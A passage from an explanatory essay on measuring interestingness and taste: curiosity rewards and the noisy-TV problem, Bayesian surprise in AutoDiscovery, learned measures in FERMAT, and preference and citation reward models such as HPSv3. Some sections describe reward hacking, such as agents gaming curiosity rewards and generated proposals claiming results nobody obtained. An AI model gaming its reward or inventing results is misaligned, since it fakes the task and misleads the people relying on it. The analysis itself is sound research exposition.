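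The grid world in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) makes the arithmetic easy to see. An agent walks around a grid of 30 by 30 cells and tries to predict the 200 binary digits that each cell displays. In half of the grid the digits are learnable. In the other half they change at random on every visit, so the best possible prediction is 0.5 for every digit, which is always wrong by 0.5. The total error, measured as a distance, is then

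$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.07.$$

If the reward is prediction error, the agent gets less and less reward from the learnable half as it learns, but it keeps getting about 7.07 per visit from the random half indefinitely.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tests the problem in a simulated maze containing a television that changed channel at random whenever the agent took a particular action. The television drastically slowed learning, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes television-watching as reward hacking, which seems right because the agent collects the exploration reward without exploring.

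One remedy is to have the agent predict only features that its actions can affect. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) proposes this because an agent that tried to predict every pixel would stay curious forever about things like leaves moving in the wind. However, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that an agent that can change a television's channel does affect the screen, so it still gets stuck watching it.

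Learning progress deals with the noisy television more directly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot. Prediction error includes both kinds, but learning progress responds only to the reducible kind, because an error that stays at 7.07 shows no improvement.

That is the theory, but progress is hard to measure. The 2017 paper on leaves mentions progress as a possible solution and says that no computationally feasible way of measuring it was then known. The simplest method, comparing the error now with the error a moment ago, confuses learning with a change of scene. *BAMDP Shaping* points out that prediction error rises when the agent looks at the television and falls when it looks away. If the reward counted only the falls, an agent could collect it by glancing back and forth. A sound measure has to test the old predictor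 and the new one on the same data:

$$r = L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far. That gets expensive as $h$ grows, and Schmidhuber lists cheaper measurement as a task for future work.

Even a fair comparison of errors can miss learning. A model's error may stay level for a long time, or rise, while its internal parameters change in ways that improve its predictions later. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) therefore treats learning progress as an abstract target, and prediction error and its rate of change as proxies for it. The method it proposes, which looks at how the model's parameters move, is also a proxy for learning progress, which is itself a substitute for interest.

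### Learnable trivia

If the measurement problem were completely solved, learning progress would score all three screens correctly, but it still couldn't distinguish a pattern worth learning from one that isn't. Zhang and colleagues' silverware robot is one example. Similarly, if one program saves 600 bits by learning the bus timetable of a town nobody visits and another saves 600 bits by learning how planets move, the formula gives both finds the same interest score.

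Schmidhuber's partial answer is to base the reward on how much a regularity shortens the description of everything the observer has seen. The law of gravity, for example, shortens the description of falling apples as well as planets. On this view, deep regularities earn more reward because they apply to so many observations. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large reductions of this sort.

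General laws do apply almost everywhere, but bits measure the volume of data, not its importance. An hour of video of patterned wallpaper takes up more storage than a century of planetary positions, so a slightly better model of the wallpaper could save more bits than a new law of motion. Counting saved bits works best for an observer with a broad and balanced history, which a program that chooses its own observations may lack.

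A search rewarded for learning progress can also generate trivial things to learn. For example, a program that designs wallpaper and is rewarded for learning the patterns can keep inventing designs, each with a new simple rule. A weak learner that has to master each rule from scratch would score higher than a strong one, because it would keep earning reward until the rules ran out, while the strong learner would eventually grasp the whole family of rules and learn nothing from further designs.

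Schmidhuber limits the theory to the pleasure of learning and deliberately leaves out other pleasures, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss. This omission is reasonable in a theory of curiosity but serious in a reward function for pictures or theorems, because people also care what a picture or theorem is about and what they could do with it.

### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

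A 1995 version of Schmidhuber's reward replaced the compressed description with the learner's beliefs, and measured the KL divergence between those beliefs before and after an observation. Itti and Baldi later named this quantity Bayesian surprise and found that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier measures. It also passes the television test, because once a viewer is sure that the pixels are random, another random frame doesn't change that belief.

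*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to scientific hypotheses. The AutoDiscovery system receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about its result, then writes the code and interprets the output.

The system measures belief by asking the model repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results of the analysis and then with them. For the model GPT-4o it asked $n = 30$ times in each round. If the model answers "true" $k_0$ times before and $k_1$ times after, the two beliefs are

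$$P_{\text{before}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_0,\; 1 + n - k_0),$$

$$P_{\text{after}} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_0 + k_1,\; 1 + 2n - k_0 - k_1).$$

A Beta distribution expresses uncertainty about a probability, and $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ has mean $a/(a+b)$. Bayesian surprise is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{after}} \parallel P_{\text{before}})$. The system counts a hypothesis as surprising only if the mean belief also crosses 0.5.

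Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment, which gives a mean of $25/32 \approx 0.78$. If it answers "true" 3 times out of 30 afterwards, the new mean is $28/62 \approx 0.45$ and the hypothesis scores 1. If it answers "true" 9 times, the new mean is $34/62 \approx 0.55$ and the score is 0, even though the share of "true" answers has dropped from 80 percent to 30 percent. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, the size of the divergence does not affect the search. A revision in February 2026 replaced this reward with a continuous one based on the change in mean belief.

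The formula includes the earlier answers because the model's new answers don't take them into account. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, which GPT-4o initially rated at 0.96. After they presented 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the rating fell to 0.51, as if there had been no prior. Combining both rounds of answers with the formula gave 0.74.

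The surprise scores then guide a tree search. Each node of the tree is a hypothesis, and the model proposes its children after reading the experiments on the branch above it. To decide where to expand, the system compares nodes by

$$\mathrm{UCT}(H) = \frac{\text{surprises at or below } H}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\text{parent of } H)}{N(H)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them.

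Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than simpler strategies using the same reward. But with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, always expanding the best node did just as well.

### Surprising to people, but no more interesting

To find out whether people shared the language model's surprise, Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with four rewards and recruited people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields to assess more than 500 of the resulting hypotheses. For the three alternative rewards, the system asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. The table gives the average human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

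| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

On surprise, the belief-based reward scores 0.67, which is 0.46 points ahead of the next best. That overall average is oddly higher than the figures for annotators with low, medium and high familiarity with the data (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62), but the lead is far too large for this to matter. The same model did worst when asked outright whether a hypothesis was surprising. Measuring how the model's beliefs changed therefore worked much better than asking for its opinion, although a yes-or-no question is only one of many ways to have a model judge interestingness directly.

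The other two columns show practically no difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interestingness and usefulness lack a clear meaning, so automatic versions of them are unlikely to be good guides. Another possible reading is that surprise is a poor substitute for interest. Bayesian surprise produced six times as much human surprise as asking the model about surprise, but the hypotheses were no more interesting.

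The survey can't show which reading is right. Respondents rated how far they believed each hypothesis, whether knowing the truth about it would be useful, and whether it was interesting. The wording suggests that they were judging questions they couldn't yet answer, and a dull question can have a fascinating answer. They also spent a median of only 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, about one minute each, which Hume would have considered too little time to examine them properly.

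A surprising result may also be wrong. Suppose the system tests 500 effects, none of which exists, at the usual 5 percent significance level. About 25 will look real by chance, and each one that the model had doubted may count as a surprise. A true effect can also be missed. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the model had believed and the data failed to support, and a small dataset can fail to support a true hypothesis. Agarwal and colleagues had two annotators check 175 experiments on one dataset, and about 98 percent were valid and correctly coded. That rules out many mistakes in design and code, but not chance results in a particular sample, which a search for surprises is especially likely to pick up.

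### Programs that score mathematical concepts

Novelty, surprise and learning progress are all measured by formulas that a researcher chose in advance. Early programs for mathematical discovery relied on even more such choices. AM, which Douglas Lenat built in 1977, used 243 hand-written rules of thumb to explore sets and numbers. HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, combined a small set of operations for making concepts with hand-written measures of how interesting the results were.

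In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) use a search to find the measure instead. Their environment, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and builds new ones by fixed operations like HR's. For instance, fixing $x$ at 2 in the relation "$x$ divides $y$" gives the concept of an even number. FERMAT can also form conjectures and send them to an automatic prover. The number of possible next steps soon becomes enormous, so the system needs a score $\mathcal{I}(m, S)$ for how interesting a concept $m$ is, given the theory $S$ built so far.

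Each candidate for $\mathcal{I}$ is a short Python program that can look up facts about a concept, such as how many steps it took to build, how many later concepts use it, and how many known examples it has. FERMAT uses the program to score the existing definitions, picks some of the high scorers, tries operations on them, and scores the results before choosing a step.

An outer reward then judges the scoring program. Tsoukalas and colleagues compiled a list $\mathcal{E}$ of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems, mostly from an introductory number theory textbook, and a second list of 67 for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. FERMAT runs for 60 seconds under the guidance of the program and earns one point for every listed item that it rediscovers. With $\gamma$ as a discount on later rewards, the best measure is

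$$\mathcal{I}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{I}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{E}}(S_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{E}}$ is 1 if step $a_t$ produces an item on the list and 0 otherwise.

A language model searches for $\mathcal{I}^*$ by reading some of the best-scoring programs so far and writing a new one, which FERMAT tests. This loop is an existing method called FunSearch. In EvoAbstract, Tsoukalas and colleagues' version, a model also picks out useful pieces of code every eight rounds and stores them for reuse. The table shows the average number of listed items that FERMAT rediscovered in a run.

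| Score guiding FERMAT | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random steps) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
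| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best hand-written rule, comprehensibility, is also the simplest. It is 1 divided by the number of steps taken to build the concept. Novelty does about as well as chance, although this may not be a fair test of it. The formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print gives the share of known concepts that have exactly the same examples, which goes up as a concept gets less novel.

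Searching for the measure helped most when FERMAT started from basic arithmetic, where it more than doubled the best score of any other method. EvoAbstract's small lead over FunSearch there is weak evidence that it is better, because its results varied widely across only four runs. When the system started from zero and the successor function, which adds one, it reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. When it started from basic arithmetic, it reached powers and prime numbers. It rarely found the listed conjectures, and even the best average covers only about 13 percent of the list.

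The winning programs are readable weighted sums of ordinary features. One of them gives its largest weight, 0.2, to a concept's connections with earlier and later concepts, and smaller weights to features such as depth of construction and the balance between examples and counterexamples. Those features are not enough by themselves. GPT-4o wrote sensible-looking programs from similar features in a single attempt, but most did little better than random steps. One of these programs rewarded complexity and connections so heavily that FERMAT built ever more convoluted concepts, since each new layer raised the score.

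The evolved measures also overrate the concept "equals", which is useful at the start but then leads FERMAT to produce many redundant or empty statements about equality. Under the outer reward this wastes only time, because a dull concept loses no points and may lead to one on the list. A high score therefore means roughly that a concept is worth building on, which is one part of interestingness and doesn't require the concept to be interesting in itself.

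The outer reward also brings human judgement back in, because the search fits its programs to a textbook, which is one record of what mathematicians single out. Tsoukalas and colleagues measured success on the same lists that guided the search, so their figures don't show whether a program that leads back to prime numbers would also lead to a good concept that nobody has defined. FERMAT might already have built such a concept, but the outer reward would have given it zero.

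## Preferences learned from people's choices

The textbook behind FERMAT's list of concepts records what a few authors thought worth including. Developers can collect far more judgements by showing people two candidates and asking which they prefer. They use the answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts people's preferences and serves as the reward function. It can score candidates that nobody has looked at, as a search requires.

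Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because people use rating scales differently. Two people who like the same picture best may rate it 7 and 5 out of 10. But a comparison doesn't include a score, so a formula has to calculate scores from many comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard formula goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They assumed that each candidate has a score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one over the other. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores of two images made from the same prompt $c$. The probability that a person prefers the first is

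$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so people should choose the first image 73 percent of the time. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

Nobody observes the scores themselves. Training starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Write $r_h$ for the score of the image that a person chose and $r_l$ for the score of the one they rejected. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

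$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(x_h \succ x_l \mid c) = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_l-r_h}\right).$$

The higher the probability the model gave to the person's choice, the smaller the loss. If the first image scores 2 and the second scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks the first and 1.31 when they pick the second. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) shows that the losses of several well-known image scorers are written differently but reduce to this one.

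Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. If people only compare images made from the same prompt, adding a different amount to the scores for each prompt would fit their choices equally well. So if a picture of a cat scores 12 and a picture of a bridge, made from a different prompt, scores 6, that doesn't necessarily mean people prefer the cat.

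The gap also measures how reliably people choose, not how much they care. If everyone prefers one of two nearly identical pictures, even very slightly, the gap has to be huge. Nor does the gap distinguish disagreement from indecision. It is 1 whether 73 percent of people firmly prefer the first picture and the rest firmly prefer the second, or everyone is undecided and picks the first picture 73 percent of the time.

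### What a choice records

The formula can be fitted to any set of choices, so what the score means depends on what those choices record. "Human preference" can mean at least four things. Suppose people compare a deliberately blurred photograph of a crowd with a sharp one. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| What the data record | How to collect it | Share choosing the blurred photograph | Score of the blurred photograph minus the sharp one |
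|---|---|---|---|
| A quick choice | Ask for a click within a few seconds | 30% | −0.85 |
| A considered judgement | Ask the same people after a proper look | 50% | 0 |
| An expert verdict | Ask experienced photographers | 80% | +1.39 |
| Which one is better | No known method | Unknown | Unknown |

A reward model trained on the clicks would steer a search away from blur, and one trained on the photographers' choices would steer it towards blur, even if both predicted their own data perfectly.

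Clicks are the right data for someone who designs thumbnails, since viewers will only glance at them. A developer who wants pictures that people will still like next year needs considered judgements, and usually has to infer them from clicks. Experts have the practice and experience of comparison that Hume required of a true judge, but they also share fashions and training. Even a unanimous expert verdict is only evidence of quality, like the verdict of the readers of Kant's young poet, so the last row of the table remains empty.

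### The same choices can fit opposite values

Using clicks as evidence of something deeper runs into a problem that more clicks won't solve. Write $v(x)$ for how much a person values an image on reflection, and $b(x)$ for the pull of anything that sways a hurried choice, such as bright colour. The chance of choosing the first image then depends on the totals:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left([v(x_1)+b(x_1)]-[v(x_2)+b(x_2)]\right)}}.$$

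If people value two images at 2 and 1 and colour doesn't affect their choices, they choose the first image 73 percent of the time. If they instead value the images at 1 and 2, but bright colour adds 2 to the first, the totals are 3 and 2, and they still choose the first image 73 percent of the time. Another million choices of the same kind would give more exact totals but wouldn't separate the images' value from the effect of colour.

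Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that an observer already knows everything a person would do in every situation, which they call the policy $\pi$. A "planner" $p$ stands for all of the person's reasoning, including its flaws, and turns the person's reward function $R$ into behaviour:

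$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$ will do. The exact opposite of the true reward fits too. Let $-p$ be a perverse planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so someone who loves paintings and pursues them sensibly behaves exactly like someone who hates paintings and always acts against their own wishes.

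Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't work for inferring preferences from choices. The perverse explanation is barely longer than the sensible one. An even stranger one, that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, may be shorter than either. A realistic account would have to include many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

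That last step is open to doubt. If human behaviour comes from something like desires combined with biases, the realistic account might also be the shortest description of that behaviour, even if it is long. But the perverse explanation would be about the same length, since it differs by little more than two minus signs. Which of the two is shorter can depend on the language used to write them, so comparing their lengths is a poor way to decide what people want.

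A developer who only wants to predict which images people will click on may not need to separate value from error, because the sum of the two is enough for prediction and can be learned from their choices. But a search raises that sum by whatever means are available, and it may be easier to add colour than value. This is one source of reward hacking in image generation.

Another reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to add an assumption about how people err. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour. The Bradley–Terry formula contains such an assumption, because it treats errors as random and sets the pull $b$ to zero. That rules out the perverse explanation, but it also counts every systematic error as a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming,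 Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Anyone who read this as a preference would conclude that the student likes losing sleep and finishing late.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data instead. They simulated agents with known biases, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence, that moved around a grid of rewards, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. Because the problem can't be solved without assumptions, they either revealed the true rewards for some tasks or assumed that the agents were close to optimal. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning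 the bias.

For images, the counterpart of revealing some true rewards would be to ask people to judge some of the same pairs again, slowly. If they choose bright pictures when judging quickly but reject them when judging slowly, the difference gives an estimate of $b$. This still assumes that slow judgements are closer to what people value, which few people would dispute.

### HPSv3

HPSv3, built by Ma and colleagues, is a large and carefully documented reward model for images. It passes the prompt and the image to Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and a small network turns the output into a score.

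Earlier scorers gave each image a single number. HPSv3 gives an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula across the whole range of likely scores:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \frac{\mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1,\sigma_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2,\sigma_2)}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}\,dr_1\,dr_2.$$

The spread is meant to allow for annotators' mistakes, and it moves the prediction towards 50 percent. With averages of 2 and 1 and a spread of 1 for each image, the prediction falls from 73 percent to about 68. Including the spread raised accuracy on the main test only from 76.3 to 76.9 percent. The choice of vision-language model mattered far more, since a version built on the older image-text model CLIP reached 63.5 percent.

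The HPSv3 dataset contains 1.08 million images with their prompts and 1.17 million comparisons. It includes real photographs as well as the output of 16 image generators. The final training set was a slightly different mixture of about 1.52 million pairs:

| Source | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New pairs judged by annotators | 652,000 |
| HPDv2, an earlier dataset | 250,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic, in which users chose between images | 350,000 |
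| ImageReward, an earlier annotated dataset | 120,000 |
| Midjourney users' own picks | 150,000 |

Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each new pair. About 56 percent were women and 89 percent were between 18 and 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics together rather than consider only how well the picture matched the text. In two examples that Ma and colleagues describe, answers took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest took less than one. If these examples are typical, the annotators judged the new pairs quickly.

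HPSv3 predicted these choices correctly 76.9 percent of the time on the main test, compared with 65.6 percent for the best earlier scorer. When Ma and colleagues used it to rank image generators by average score, the ranking correlated at 0.94 with people's own. They also used it to steer generation by repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring image, adding noise to it and running the generator on it again. People preferred the results to those of the same procedure guided by ImageReward's scorer in 87 percent of comparisons. This is encouraging for short searches with a few rounds of selection, which optimize a score much less strongly than training does.

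### What happens when disagreement is left out

Before joining the project, annotators had to pass a test based on 600 pairs that twenty professional artists had judged. Each applicant saw 20 of these pairs and had to agree with the artists on at least 16, or 80 percent. The test screens out careless clicking very well, since someone who guessed would pass only about 0.6 percent of the time. But it also excludes people with different taste. An applicant whose preferences match the artists' on 90 percent of pairs would pass about 96 percent of the time, while one who matches them on 70 percent would pass only about 24 percent.

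For the second filter, Ma and colleagues kept only the newly annotated pairs with a confidence above 95 percent for training. Confidence isn't simply the share of votes, since one pair with a vote of 8 to 1 had a confidence of 98 percent. They added the choices of Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney users to the training mixture without this filter.

Removing contested pairs gets rid of many mistakes, but it doesn't make the score neutral about the things people disagree on. Suppose 97 percent of annotators prefer a sharp photograph to one blurred by accident, but only 60 percent prefer it to one blurred for effect. The filter keeps the first kind of pair and drops the second, so the model learns that sharpness is worth about 3.5 points. It may then apply the same penalty to deliberate blur, although a 60 percent preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. The score would then imply that 3 percent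 of annotators prefer the deliberate blur, when 40 percent do, and a search guided by it would treat the pictures they prefer as failures.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this criticism of HPSv3, arguing that unconventional preferences would show up in disagreement. To test several scorers, they took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite them to ask for effects that people usually avoid, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators produced one picture from each version of the caption. Given the rewritten caption, a scorer then had to pick the picture that fitted it better. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgements agreed closely with people's.

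HPSv3 chose correctly only 38.1 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, a model that matches images to text and has no training on preferences, reached 96.5 percent, so the captions weren't too difficult. Ma and colleagues list who made the choices in each scorer's dataset, and comparing that list with these results shows a pattern.

| Scorer | Who made the choices | Correct picks in the test by Guo and colleagues |
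|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users | 85.1% |
| HPS | Users | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Annotators | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Mostly annotators | 38.1% |

A user who asked for a gloomy picture has a reason to choose the gloomy one, but an annotator who sees someone else's prompt for a few seconds may just choose the prettier picture. The pattern is only suggestive, since the scorers also differ in their underlying models and training images. The filters may not be the main cause of HPSv3's result either, because its annotators were told to consider more than how well an image matched the text. Retraining HPSv3 with the contested pairs put back would have separated these explanations, but Guo and colleagues didn't do this.

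They found the same bias with real photographs. From a photography dataset, they collected 2,928 pictures with effects such as deliberate blur or heavy grain, and generated a clean image of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, even when the prompt asked for the effect. In the basic Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that size means 99.7 percent of people would prefer the clean image.

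Guo and colleagues also report that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 and about 10,000 real paintings average 5.86, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15. This evidence is weaker because the scores come from different prompts, and HPSv3 was not trained to make scores comparable across prompts.

### Citations as votes

Research ideas take much longer to judge than pictures, and few people are qualified to judge them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use choices scientists have already made, treating each citation as a vote. They appeal to Hume's idea of a joint verdict of qualified judges. The people who cite a paper are mostly qualified, but they may cite it because it describes a standard tool, because everyone else cites it, or because they think it is wrong.

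From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs, matching papers from the same subfield with similar publication dates. They treated the paper with more citations as the preferred one. They kept a pair only if its citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30 percent of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 75 citations would be excluded, because the difference is only 25 percent of the higher count. Physics papers made up 83 percent of the pairs.

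Scientific Judge, which they trained on these pairs, is a language model that reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it predicts will have more citations. It doesn't give each paper a Bradley–Terry score. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one printed example, it picks a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data, partly because optimisation methods stay in use for longer.

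The most accurate version, with 30 billion parameters, was correct on 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. The model had to answer correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The test pairs were easier than many of the training pairs, because the two papers' citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count.

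Tong and colleagues then tested the same model on other kinds of pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores, which measure online attention | 599 | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 70.6% |

The result for 2025 makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorised which papers became famous. The result for reviewers' scores is the best evidence that the model learned something about quality, since reviewers read the whole paper before anyone has cited it. But that test also left out disagreement, because Tong and colleagues removed the half of each year's submissions on which reviewers' ratings varied most, then compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of the rest. Online attention is harder to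 interpret, because a model that had learned to recognise fashionable topics would also predict it well.

Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair had the same author or dealt with closely related topics, so fame and topic do not explain all of the improvement.

### A tournament of ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a judge as the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each paper it writes $G = 8$ proposals. The 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge, whose accuracy on the main test is 77.3 percent, compares every proposal with every other, 28 comparisons in all. The reward for proposal $o_i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

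$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(o_i,o_j),$$

where $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if $o_i$ wins and 0 if it loses. A proposal that wins five of its seven comparisons gets $5/7 \approx 0.71$. The average within a group is always one half, so the best of eight poor ideas earns as much as the best of eight brilliant ones. The reward can teach the model to outdo its own earlier proposals, but it provides no standard for when an idea is worth carrying out.

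The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker beat its untrained version on 81.5 percent of 200 test papers, and on 83 percent of papers published after the training period.

Three AI models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided all of these wins by voting on which of the two proposals for each paper would get more citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by showing that it picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4 percent of the time. However, that test used abstracts reporting what someone found, and a proposal can describe results that nobody obtained. The prompt asked for an abstract written as if for a typical academic paper, and a printed example from the untrained model describes successful experiments that never took place. The panel can't check such results from an abstract and may favor proposals that include them.

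In a comparison run, Tong and colleagues trained the same model with a judge that had never seen the citation pairs, and the model still beat its untrained version 73 percent of the time. This suggests that most of the gain over 50 percent came from learning to write proposals that a language model prefers. The citation data added 8.5 points, which suggests that the trained judge passed on something that the panel also associates with citations. It would take laboratory experiments to find out whether the ideas themselves are better.

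### Verdicts that arrive late

Rewarding ideas for their predicted citations might favour the wrong ones even if the predictions were perfect, because science can take decades to recognise a good idea. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, which is called stellar parallax. Nobody could see any shift, which counted as a serious objection. Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, but his model predicted the planets' positions no better than the old Earth-centred one and still needed many small auxiliary circles. Friedrich Bessel first measured the parallax of a star in 1838.

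Kepler's simpler orbits and Newton's theory of gravity had persuaded most astronomers that the Earth orbits the Sun long before Bessel's decisive measurement of stellar parallax. This is encouraging for efforts to learn scientific taste from what scientists do, but the astronomers' judgement took generations to form. A reward based on their response to Copernicus in 1550 would have reflected how useful they found his book at the time.

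The same kind of reasoning can also succeed once and fail the next time. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the oddity in 1915. A judge working from titles and abstracts would have had good reason to rate the second proposal as highly as the first.

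Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact over an unlimited future. If $c_t(p)$ is the number of citations that paper $p$ receives in year $t$, its impact is

$$I(p) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[c_t(p)].$$

The labels can only include citations received so far. These cover many years for older papers, but the test on papers from 2025 used citation counts from July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication.

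Suppose one paper receives 30, 10 and 5 citations in its first three years and none afterwards, while another receives 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 in its first six. After two years the first leads by 40 to 5, enough to pass even the stricter filter for test pairs. After six years the second leads by 80 to 45. Dropping close pairs doesn't remove errors like this, because the early counts favor the wrong paper by a wide margin.

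Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers with high potential get few citations at first, and suggest that modelling how citations develop over time may help. This could work if slow starters differ from failures in their early years, as the second paper does here with its steady growth. But a newly proposed idea has no citation history, so the judge would have to recognise a slow starter from its abstract alone, by its resemblance to earlier slow starters.

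## AI models as judges of human taste

Training Scientific Judge required hundreds of thousands of pairs of papers. It would take much less work to collect no judgements and instead ask a general language or vision-language model which of two candidates is more interesting or more beautiful. A model used this way is called an AI judge.

The case for AI judges starts from the fact that people constantly write about what they find interesting, dull, moving or ugly. A model trained on a large share of that writing may have absorbed notions of taste that nobody can state as a rule. Sibley's argument doesn't exclude this, because a program can learn a function that no one can write down. But a search can rely on an AI judge only if four things are true:

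1. The model has absorbed what people find interesting or beautiful, and not just how they talk about it.
2. A prompt can bring this out reliably.
3. The model's judgement extends to things unlike those in its training data, since the search is supposed to find new things.
4. The judgement stays sound when the search selects for the model's approval.

### Agreement with people

In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) compared people's judgments of how interesting photographs are with those of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They first asked about 1,000 Flickr photographs one at a time, but both people and GPT-4o called nearly every picture interesting, so the answers told them almost nothing. They then made 2,500 random pairs and had five online workers choose the more interesting photograph in each. They asked GPT-4o the same question twice, swapping the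 order of the photographs the second time.

In 36 percent of the pairs, GPT-4o picked whichever photograph came second. Abdullahu and Grabner dropped those pairs. On the rest, the model agreed with the majority of the workers 66.2 percent of the time. A search that asked only once, in random order, would do worse. On the dropped pairs the answer depends only on position, so it would be right about half the time, and overall agreement would be roughly

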